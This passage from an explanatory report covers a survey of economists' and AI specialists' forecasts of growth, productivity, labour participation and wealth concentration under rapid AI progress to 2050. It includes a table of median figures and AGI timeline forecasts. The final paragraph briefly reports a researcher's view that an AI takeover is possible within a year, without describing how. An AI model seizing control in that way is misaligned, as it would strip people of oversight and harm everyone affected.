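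The survey also asked what would happen if AI progress were rapid, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, its own summary of the results. The median answers from economists, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) sets out, were these:

| American economy | 2025 | Rapid progress, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2050 |
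|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Even in this scenario, economists expect unemployment well below Amodei's 10–20%. Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so the third row is a better guide to lost jobs. The survey attributes about half of the fall by 2050, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest reflects an ageing population. Blockchain.News' *Economists Forecast Modest 2030–2050 GDP Gains Despite Rapid AI Progress* (2026) gives a median of 58% for 2050 when economists did not have to assume rapid progress.

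The forecasts behind the medians differ widely. For labour force participation in 2050 with rapid AI progress, the 10th to 90th percentile range is 45.5% to 61%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The low end would mean losing more than a quarter of today's workforce, while the high end would be above what economists expect without assuming rapid AI progress.

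AI specialists expect the same level of capability to raise growth more than economists do. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the specialists' median forecast of annual growth for 2050 in the rapid scenario was 5.3%, against the economists' 3.5%. An economy doubles in about 13 years at 5.3% and in 20 at 3.5%. Both figures are far below the 30% a year that some growth models produce under full automation.

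The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 (InvestmentNews, *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, 2026), before the year's main mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Economists would probably now give rapid progress more than a 14% chance, but this alone would not change their growth forecasts much. If the medians are treated as averages, raising the chance from 14% to 50% lifts expected growth in 2050 from 2.5% to only about 2.9%, because these economists think that even very capable AI would have only a moderate effect.

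Forecasts of AI itself range widely. In February 2026, about 2,000 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year, but also that many people are sceptical. If AI does surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the economists' forecast for their rapid scenario can be tested directly. Growth near 3.3% would favour the economists, while growth already above 5% would suggest that they had underestimated AI's effect on the economy, as others underestimated its progress in mathematics.
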